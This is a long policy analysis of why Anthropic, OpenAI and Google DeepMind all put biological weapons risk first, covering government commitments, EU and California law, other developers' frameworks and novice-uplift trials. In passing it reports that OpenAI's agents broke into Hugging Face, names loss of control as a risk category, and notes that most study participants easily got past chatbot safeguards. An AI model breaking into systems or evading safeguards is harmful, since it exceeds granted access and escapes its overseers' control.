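In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary promises to the Biden administration, including one to test their models for "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks two months later.

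The companies promised significant attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias. METR later found four threats in all three companies' frameworks. Three of them (biology, hacking and self-replication) are on the White House list, but the fourth, automated AI research, isn't. None of the companies included bias in its framework. The list could therefore explain much of what the frameworks had in common, though each company still had to decide which parts to keep.

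It could even account for their focus on unskilled attackers. The White House text asks companies to study how models might "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development. It came out a month after the two papers by Sandbrink and by Soice and colleagues that made a similar argument about non-experts. A company could have picked up the idea from its own promise to the government without reading either paper. (Whoever drafted the promise may have read them, of course.)

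The timing best supports an influence on Google DeepMind, whose framework came ten months after the White House commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun testing for biological risk, so the commitments' list of risks more likely confirmed their priority than created it. Both companies' first frameworks also covered nuclear weapons, which the list leaves out.

The companies also promised to "establish or join a forum" for developing shared standards. Five days after the announcement, four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum. An outsider can't treat the official list and the industry network as completely separate explanations for the companies' similar misuse priorities, because the companies promised to act on both in the same document.

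### One phrase in five documents

The wording of later official lists suggests that they share a common source, so they may not independently confirm that weapons and hacking deserve attention. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, which appears in the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*. The code uses nearly the same phrase about weapons as the White House but leaves out a comma. The same comma is missing from the EU's AI Act, in a passage that attributes its list of dangers to "international approaches" (European Commission's *Recital 110*).

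The EU then produced a Code of Practice to help developers comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, has a longer version of the phrase. OpenAI uses that version in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy it wrote to meet its legal duties.

| Document | Wording on weapons |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | "development, design, acquisition, or use" |
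| G7 code (Hiroshima AI Process), 2023 | "development, design acquisition, or use" |
| EU AI Act (European Commission), 2024 | "development, design acquisition, or use" |
| EU Code (Future of Life Institute), 2025 | "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" |
| OpenAI's governance framework | "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" |

OpenAI promised in 2023 to examine how its models might help people make weapons. Governments repeated similar language in successive texts, and it became part of a legal duty on OpenAI. This is a normal way to write international rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the G7 code as building on the members' existing policies in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. But an outsider should count the five documents as little more than one judgement about which dangers matter. The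 EU Code adds the most, because its drafters narrowed a longer list, which included bias and threats to privacy, to four dangers.

### What the EU and California require

Those four dangers are CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers following the Code must always assess all four and look for others. The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act.

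California enacted its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
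- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's list does not include manipulation. It also leaves out cases where a person uses a model as a hacking assistant and supervises every step, although that is a central case of cyber misuse. California's law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

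### OpenAI's legal list and its own list

OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes further than the law requires. Comparing the two documents therefore helps separate what the law requires from what OpenAI chose to do.

| Danger | EU Code | SB 53 | Governance framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
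| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Three tiers | Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Listed, but no tier of their own | Research Category |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Three tiers | Tracked Category |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Listed, but no tiers described | Removed in April 2025 |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Several Research Categories |
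| Automated AI research | Within loss of control | Not listed separately | Within loss of control | Tracked Category |

The law has clearly affected how OpenAI treats manipulation. The company had removed persuasion from its main list of dangers, but it includes manipulation in the governance framework because the EU Code requires developers to assess it. OpenAI describes no capability levels for manipulation and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. It calls its approach exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, much as Google does with its own manipulation threshold.

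The law has had less effect on how OpenAI treats biology. The EU and California both group the four kinds of CBRN weapon together, but OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and tests for biology first. Its legal document also reuses the High and Critical thresholds for these weapons from its voluntary one, almost word for word, as the top two tiers.

If legal pressure (DiMaggio and Powell's coercive imitation) had produced the common priorities, the companies should be more alike where the law applies than where it doesn't. Their own frameworks differ on manipulation and nuclear weapons. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, after the EU and California had both listed radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Yet all three companies kept biological weapons in their frameworks, so legal pressure probably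 isn't the main reason they cover them.

Google's manipulation threshold is the best candidate for a case of law influencing a voluntary framework. Google added it in September 2025, two months after the EU published the final Code, but attributes the addition to its own research.

The new rules also came too late to explain the stronger biological safeguards of 2025. Anthropic activated its safeguards in May, before the final Code, and California passed its law after all three companies had acted. Drafts of the Code were available earlier, and METR used the third as the main basis for its *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer. But a draft that listed four dangers gave no company a particular reason to act on biology first.

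### Governments as testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, test models from competing developers. In late 2024, they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The British institute has also tested Google DeepMind's models.

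In a typical test, the developer gives the institute early access to a model, the institute tests it with its own questions and tasks, and the developer receives the findings before deciding how to release the model. A mistake by the institute could therefore affect several companies, as could a mistake in a shared private test. But government testers have advantages over a private consultant. They may see secret intelligence about real attackers, and they can compare unreleased models from companies that would not show them to each other.

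Anthropic's framework predates both institutes, so they can't have created its priority. They may help preserve that priority, because a company that expects government biologists to examine its next model has good reason to examine the model first.

Governments also have some ties to the private network. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code praise the British institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies also give governments information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing one unnamed person, reports that OpenAI held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. If an official later repeated OpenAI's concerns to Anthropic, Anthropic might mistake them for a separate government judgement.

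European rules may lead the companies to rely more on the same evaluators. Under the Code, developers should have their models tested by outsiders who have no financial, operational or management dependence on them. Competing developers can use the same outsiders, so one small group could test all three companies' models and count as independent each time. The Code also encourages developers to share testing methods and lets them use estimates produced jointly with other developers when they forecast how soon their models will reach a new level of risk.

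The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on 24 October 2026, also links the state to all three companies. According to the Cabinet Office, the government is contributing £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in kind and Anthropic up to £100 million in kind. Google DeepMind is a research partner and will also look to provide access to its models. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, not on testing AI models for danger. It came three years after the first framework and resulted from the companies' interest in biology, but its planned scientific advisory committee could become another shared source of advice for them.

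### What the models themselves showed

AI companies train their models on much of the same published science and use similar methods, so rival models tend to acquire similar skills within months of each other. Companies that tested the models separately could have become worried at about the same time without consulting one another.

The results METR has collected fit this explanation. OpenAI found that two early versions of o1 could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats, which put them at its "medium" level. It later judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in trials with novices, on automated work towards acquiring a pathogen, and on published biology questions. By spring 2025, models from all three companies scored higher than the average expert on the Virology Capabilities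 Test.

OpenAI made its "on the cusp" judgement in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated its new safeguards, so it was not simply copying Anthropic when it took similar action in July. Google's finding in August was weaker than the other two, which also suggests that each company was looking at its own results, since a company that only wanted to match its competitors could have announced the same conclusion.

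Some rough arithmetic shows how much common evidence could explain. If three companies each act at a random moment in a period of length T, the chance that all three act within a shorter time w is

3(w/T)² − 2(w/T)³

The companies acted within about ten weeks of each other. If each had acted at a random time in the same year, the chance of this would be about 10%. If similar progress in their models meant that all three were bound to act within the same six months, the chance would be about 33%. The year and the six months are invented, and companies don't act at random, because they usually announce safeguards with a new model. Similar progress makes the close timing much less surprising, even with no contact between the companies.

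Better evidence that the companies reached their priorities independently would be dated internal records showing that each company's concern rose after its own tests and before it learned of a competitor's decision. Ideally, different people would have written each company's tests. A company with a weaker model should also have waited longer to act, even after its competitors announced their decisions. If it acted when they did despite its model's poor test results, it was probably following them.

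Test results don't explain the original choice nearly as well, because the uplift measured in 2023 was small. But the companies also had the common evidence of COVID-19, which had recently killed millions of people and disrupted almost every economy. Anyone could see without an adviser's help that a deliberately released pathogen could be catastrophic. No cyberattack had done comparable damage. That difference is a good reason to fear biology more than hacking, though it is little evidence of whether a chatbot would help anyone cause a pandemic.

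### Where lawmakers got their evidence

California lawmakers drew on the companies or their advisers in reaching their conclusions, which makes official lists a less independent explanation for the companies' similar priorities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, relies on the MIT classroom exercise for its discussion of biological weapons without mentioning that the exercise had no control group. It also quotes the director of the Center for AI Safety, which helped build VCT, on the dangers of persuasive AI.

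The committee also used the International AI Safety Report, by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, and described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to favour toxicity. The system generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. The bill also followed a report from a working group that the governor had set up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a passage showing that the group thought the evidence of CBRN risk from novices had grown.

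California's legislators openly followed the industry, noting in the law that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. They required large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The EU Code likewise defines best practice as what developers of the most advanced models accept as best. If the companies agree on a poor method, both sets of rules could help entrench it.

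*Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports a stronger accusation from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. He accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering" and called it principally responsible for the states' rush to regulate. Anthropic did support SB 53, but three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had written a much broader one the year before. The law made compulsory much of what Anthropic was already doing, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was responsible for it.

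At least one adviser to officials in Washington also belonged to the private network. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes into the White House grounds. The tubes held ingredients that someone could assemble into a dangerous pathogen by following a chatbot's recipe. Casagrande founded Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that helped OpenAI write one of its biology tests. The story came out a year after the voluntary commitments, so it is weak evidence about who influenced their wording, but it shows that officials and developers were hearing from some of the same few specialists.

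### What would remain without the private network

Even if the three companies had never shared a consultant, an evaluator or an industry forum, they would very probably still have put biology on their lists, because they had promised the White House that they would test for biological risks and had just lived through a pandemic. They would probably have covered hacking too. As their models improved, they would probably have strengthened their biological safeguards within a year or so of each other, and they might well have started with unskilled attackers, whom official documents also emphasised.

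Without shared advisers and forums, the three companies would be less likely to have used the same virology questions, or to have settled on laboratory troubleshooting as a main obstacle for a novice. Those ideas didn't come from the official lists or the models' scores. It is harder to tell why the companies ranked biology above hacking. The White House, the EU and California all named both dangers without ranking them. The severity of pandemics may have been reason enough, but the companies might not have put biology first without a small group of persuasive biosecurity experts.

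If the three companies adopted a government's list of misuse priorities without checking it, their agreement would be no stronger as evidence than if they had all followed the same private advisers. It is stronger evidence if each company tested its own model with its own questions and was worried by the results. That may be roughly what happened in 2025, but it can't have happened in 2023, when they first chose biology as a priority.

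## Priorities of developers and experts outside these networks

Most developers outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also list biological weapons among the dangers they prepare for, but few clearly put biology first. Some of these developers took their wording or ideas from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the EU. Biologists and biodefence specialists disagree about how much AI adds to the danger, and some of them have ties to the organisations that advise Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

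### Six members and six non-members

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's latest review. Six of them belonged to the Forum: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The other six were:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company
- NVIDIA, the American chipmaker
- Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses
- Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models
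- Naver, a South Korean internet company
- G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi

The Frontier Model Forum's membership has stayed the same since then. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, listed the same six members for Congress in June, and the Forum had announced no new members by September.

| In the company's framework, December 2025 | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
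| Cyberattack | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Capability thresholds for any danger | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

These counts are approximate because they follow METR's brief summary of each framework. For example, the cyberattack count excludes Naver because METR mentions only biochemical weapons as an example of the misuse Naver's framework covers. The count includes Anthropic, although Anthropic listed cyberattack only as a capability that needed more investigation.

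Cohere, which is not a Forum member, is the only one of the twelve companies that leaves out biology. If membership made no difference, there would still be a 50% chance that the one company leaving it out was a non-member. The difference between six members and five non-members listing biology is therefore hardly any evidence that the Forum led any company to list it.

The gap in thresholds is wider. Every member had them, but among non-members only xAI, G42 and Magic did. Members may be more precise because they work on thresholds together, or because most are large companies with more staff to write them. The Forum also admits only companies that have already published guidelines on risk, so some of the difference may have existed before they joined.

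### What the outsiders put first

Biology and hacking are equally common concerns in both groups, so any order of priority has to be inferred from the details. In 2025, xAI came closest to putting biology first. It required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. Although xAI is outside the Forum, it is connected to the wider network because it developed its biology benchmark with SecureBio, whose tests Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also cite.

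xAI's emphasis has since become harder to read. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company writes that frontier models are already good enough to give attackers meaningful help with hacking. It writes only that they could make CBRN weapons easier to develop.

Magic lists cyberattack, automated AI research and self-replication as dangers, and adds biological weapons only "potentially". Putting hacking ahead of biology makes sense for a company that builds coding models, and it suggests that a developer's product influences its priorities even when its list is much the same as everyone else's.

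G42 has thresholds for biology and cyberattack but doesn't rank them. It also says it must develop safeguards for biological design tools, which goes further than the threshold shared by the three leading developers.

METR singles out NVIDIA and Cohere for emphasising risks in particular areas of use rather than only catastrophic ones. NVIDIA lists cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the risks it considers depend on a model's capabilities, purpose and autonomy. Cohere gives malware and child sexual exploitation as examples of malicious use, and it also covers unintended harm, such as insecure code or illegally discriminatory decisions. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not cover discrimination.

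### Borrowed lists

All six outsiders published their frameworks after the three leading developers published theirs, so they could have read the earlier frameworks before writing their own. Any priorities they copied would not independently confirm the three developers' choices.

xAI clearly borrowed. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, the company divided dangers into malicious use and loss of control. Six months later it had four domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are the EU Code's four dangers, and xAI acknowledges that it followed the Code. Its definition of loss of control comes from there too.

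xAI's definitions of CBRN and manipulation risk match Google's almost word for word. Both companies define CBRN risk as help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat. xAI credits the Code for its terminology on manipulation, but the Code's definition is quite different and concerns attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

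G42 and Magic seem to have borrowed ideas more than wording. G42's biological threshold starts with someone who has "only introductory biology experience", much like the person with an introductory biology course in OpenAI's first framework. Its second case is the design of new and more damaging weapons. Magic also has two cases, a non-expert making a pandemic agent and an expert making a new threat. The two cases alone could be a coincidence, but G42's mention of introductory biology is less likely to be one.

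METR, which originated the idea of these policies, is also a common source for them. It offers in *Published company policies* to talk to developers that are considering one. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on the EU Code, California's law and METR's own review of existing policies. If a new company adapts this sample policy, METR may count the result in its next review as one more framework that agrees with the others, even though the company started from a summary of them. METR describes its drafts as illustrations, not recommendations, but a small company with no biologists has good reason to start from one.

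Copied lists are weak evidence of which dangers are serious, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a company adapting an existing framework would list biology 95% of the time if it were a serious danger and 90% of the time if it weren't. Five such companies listing biology would multiply an observer's odds that it is a serious danger by only about 1.3. If a sixth company adapted the same framework but left biology out, the odds would halve, because that omission is twice as likely if biology isn't a serious danger. An observer who started at 50% would end at about 40%, even though five of the six companies had listed biology.

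Cohere's omission of biology doesn't deserve much weight, because Cohere doesn't seem to have started from the usual list of risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere received the lowest total, 8%, compared with 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. A company that commits to so little on paper may have left out biology without much thought, so the omission is weaker evidence than a detailed argument against including biology would be.

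Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies tended to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattack. A company that checks only the risks on its list can learn that one is less serious than it seemed, but not that the list is missing a worse one. The agreement among all twelve companies, including the network members, is therefore weaker evidence that their priorities are right.

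### Customers, model strength and law

Cohere's list may reflect its customers' concerns more than any view it has about pandemics. A bank that buys a language model will worry about insecure code and discriminatory lending, and will expect its supplier to do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sell to businesses, but they release some of the world's most capable models to the general public too.

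A company with weaker models has less reason to prepare for its models helping people make weapons. xAI probably had the strongest models of the six non-members, and in 2025 it had the most specific limit on biological answers. Model strength could explain this, but SecureBio's influence could explain it equally well, and six companies are far too few to tell which explanation is right.

Legal duties also affect the comparison, because a framework that a company wrote to satisfy a regulator is weak evidence of what it would have chosen by itself. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's law and followed the EU Code in the next version, which was the first to treat manipulation as a separate domain. The law therefore seems to have changed xAI's list more directly than it changed the three leading developers' voluntary ones.

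### Chinese developers and Mistral

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, would make a better comparison if it had published a framework. According to METR's list of research, its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models did not involve the company, unlike its tests of the Claude and GPT models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to early June, reports no published framework at DeepSeek or at two other Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

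These companies may test their models for biological weapons risks privately, even though they haven't published frameworks. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. If they did publish frameworks, the lists might mainly reflect what their government wanted, much as xAI's reflects what the EU wanted.

A Chinese framework isn't necessarily independent of Western advisers either. Concordia AI, which co-wrote one with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also works with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) to compare biology tests across countries.

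Mistral, the leading French developer, received the lowest score of the nine companies in the index. The Future of Life Institute urged it to publish a full framework and complained that its leaders consistently downplay, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of frontier models. Mistral's leaders could read the same public evidence as everyone else, so their attitude is a weak sign that the evidence doesn't force a developer to adopt the three companies' priorities. The sign is weak because a company that wants to sell models with few restrictions has a commercial reason to play down the danger. The institute may also judge sceptics harshly, since it exists to reduce large-scale risks.

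### When outsiders organise

Four of the six non-members in METR's review have links to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a cybersecurity group that NVIDIA launched in July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, lists Naver and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, among the founders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026) reports that G42 also joined.

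The Forum has published more briefs specifically about biology than about any other kind of misuse, so the contrast with the alliance is suggestive. But the alliance formed in response to a cyberattack, and its members want to promote models that anyone can download and adapt. They could have set it up even if they were very worried about biology.

Developers outside these networks are also becoming less useful as a comparison group. In September 2026, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary agreement at the White House with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The six promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, according to Qazinform's *Trump and AI leaders sign voluntary AI safety pact*. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in promising mechanisms for shutting down AI systems. Neither agreement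 necessarily affects anyone's view of biology, but both will make it harder to treat these companies' next frameworks as independent.

### Biologists and biodefence specialists

David Relman, a professor of microbiology and immunology at Stanford University, said in a September 2026 Financial Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, that there was not yet a scientific consensus on the level of risk AI poses in biology. He also warned that scientists and policymakers were unprepared. If he is right, the three companies can't have based their priority on a settled scientific view, because there still wasn't one three years later. They may have had good reasons to act before scientists agreed.

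Many security specialists took up the risks of combining AI and biology after the developers did. At a biosecurity workshop held by the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, participants discussed how the combination had gone from "a new boutique issue" two years earlier to "center stage" (CGSR 2026). Anthropic had already put biology first in 2023, which suggests that the companies took up the concern from a fairly small group of specialists, or worked it out themselves, before most of the security profession shared it. However, one workshop doesn't represent the whole profession, and some biologists had raised the danger much earlier.

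Specialists disagree partly because they are addressing different questions. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, the US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that AI systems did not understand biology well enough to design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. This conclusion is relevant to whether AI could help experts create new threats, but it offers little evidence about whether a chatbot could help a novice make a known one, which is the danger all three developers' thresholds address.

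According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), language models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) stresses that an attacker would still need synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and the two claims can both be right. He doesn't think developers should wait for proof of catastrophe, but he wants governments and companies to agree in advance which evidence would trigger which action. One trigger would be evidence that somebody without advanced expertise had used AI to solve experimental problems that previously needed an expert's judgement.

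In August 2026, Harvard University's Belfer Center published a much longer assessment, *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues. It describes a threat from several technologies developing together, with AI advice, AI-assisted design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and automated laboratories giving new people abilities that once belonged only to state programmes. Chatbots are only one part of this account, so it supports concern about biology in general more strongly than it supports the developers' emphasis on novices with chatbots.

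These assessments are also not fully independent of one another. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues thank Relman for his insights, and their core advisers included Ernest Moniz, who has led NTI, and Jason Matheny, who has led RAND. Panjabi serves on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which has the Atlantic Council's report on its website.

A bigger problem is that all of them specialise in biology or biodefence, so they are no better placed than SecureBio to rank biological misuse against hacking. A useful survey would ask biologists, computer security specialists, police, intelligence analysts and public health officials to divide a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of misuse before seeing anyone else's answer. Recruiting only at meetings on AI and biology would largely decide the result in advance.

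A ranking of misuse risks based on what attackers already do with AI might look very different. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research on how Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for help designing explosive devices. In METR's summaries, none of the twelve frameworks has a category for explosives. The developers could fairly reply that ordinary explosives kill far fewer people than a pandemic could, but that reply depends on their frameworks' focus on rare disasters.

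A developer outside the Forum would very probably still list biological weapons, as five of the six non-members did. It is much less certain what a developer free of all these influences would do, because at least three of those five appear to have borrowed from earlier frameworks. On this evidence alone, the chance that such a developer would put biology first is not much better than even. Only xAI came close to doing so, with SecureBio's help, and Magic put hacking ahead.

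## Whether priorities moved when the evidence did

People caught up in groupthink explain away unwelcome evidence, but people who have only copied one another on thin evidence should change course when better evidence arrives. In 2026, a large laboratory trial suggested that chatbots had helped novices with biology less than experts expected, and new models were much better at hacking than their predecessors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept treating biology as a serious danger, and at least two of them began to take hacking much more seriously.

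### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from all three developers, without their usual filters for dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

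In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even this could have been chance. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped a little and is unlikely to have tripled a novice's chance of success on a typical task.

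Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the chatbots. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These findings support the sceptics who stress manual skill, although growing cells also takes manual skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or a chatbot.

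The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio had announced that they were funding this trial. Hong and colleagues name both as funders, along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with the trial's design and operation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. In a post quoted by the third-party website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic had called itself a co-sponsor through the Forum and reported that a smaller laboratory study had found no evidence of uplift.

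The developers and their advisers helped pay for a trial that weakened the case for their own priority, and people they had appointed helped approve its release. Hong and colleagues had also publicly registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which would have made a disappointing result hard to hide. A group trying to avoid doubt would be unlikely to accept these conditions, so this is some of the best evidence against groupthink among the people who work on AI and biology.

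### Much larger effects on a computer

Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities reported a much larger effect the same month. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

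Novices scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) without AI and 28% with it, which beat the expert average. However, only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice sets, including VCT, so those results depend heavily on a few participants.

The two studies are compatible. A novice answering questions on a computer can do well by passing on the chatbot's answers, and the chatbots often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong. The study's one exception, a set of advanced virology design problems on which participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without, also fits this explanation. But it is weak evidence, because all the participants had received the key scientific paper and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

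The study also raised doubts about safeguards, because about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This result mostly concerns older safeguards, since Claude Opus 4, the first model with Anthropic's stronger biological safeguards, came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it.

### How the developers responded

There is no clear sign that either study led any of the three developers to change its safeguards. The developers' work on biology kept growing after February. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI published a biodefence plan in June arguing that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk, and Google DeepMind introduced an experimental watermark for AI-designed proteins in the autumn. The heads of all three companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to make synthetic DNA screening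 universal.

Anthropic continued to rely on its own trials. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists one trial on virology protocols and another on catastrophic biological scenarios (Anthropic, 2026). In June the company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" (Anthropic, 2026). By then its hardest decisions were about skilled teams, which neither study had tested.

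Anthropic did relax its biological safeguards that summer, but to reduce false alarms. Its public model, Claude Fable 5, had been switching to a weaker model whenever a filter flagged a biology question, and the filters flagged many ordinary questions about symptoms and test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85%. Anthropic still thought the danger was growing, and said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

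An earlier, more worrying result had a stronger effect on at least some developers. SecureBio and its partners sent the VCT results to the leading companies before publishing them in April 2025. According to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, xAI responded by promising virology safeguards, and OpenAI said it had added new protections against biological risks to its latest models. Anthropic included the results in its system cards without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

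Acting on bad news but not on good news may be a sign that a group explains away doubts, but it can also be sensible caution. Wrongly relaxing a safeguard could kill many people, whereas an unnecessary filter mostly wastes researchers' time. The developers also had good reasons not to rely too heavily on the laboratory trial.

### Why one trial might not change a policy

The trial tested models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models had replaced by the time the results came out. It was also too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

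By a rough calculation, four successes with AI and five without are about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles a novice's chance of finishing. A developer that had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore become about 71% confident that AI made no difference. That is a substantial change, but few companies would turn off a safeguard against mass murder with a 29% chance that it was needed. The evidence against a threefold effect is stronger, and the same calculation gives about 87% confidence that AI made no difference.

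One of the trial's co-authors defended its value and set out its limits in a post for METR (2026). The trial may have underestimated what AI can do, because many participants could have been slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice might not have helped much. The co-author also argued that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters take months to develop.

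Those are fair points, but a developer could use them to dismiss any reassuring trial. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running, and the models in the next trial will also be old by the time anyone reads the results. METR suggests running a trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though later ones should be quicker. Developers could also commit in advance to how they would respond to the results. They already say which capabilities would make them add safeguards, but they don't seem to have said what trial result would persuade them to remove any.

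METR reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. It is therefore hard to tell how much they were responding to the evidence and how much to each other, as the students in Lorenz's experiment did.

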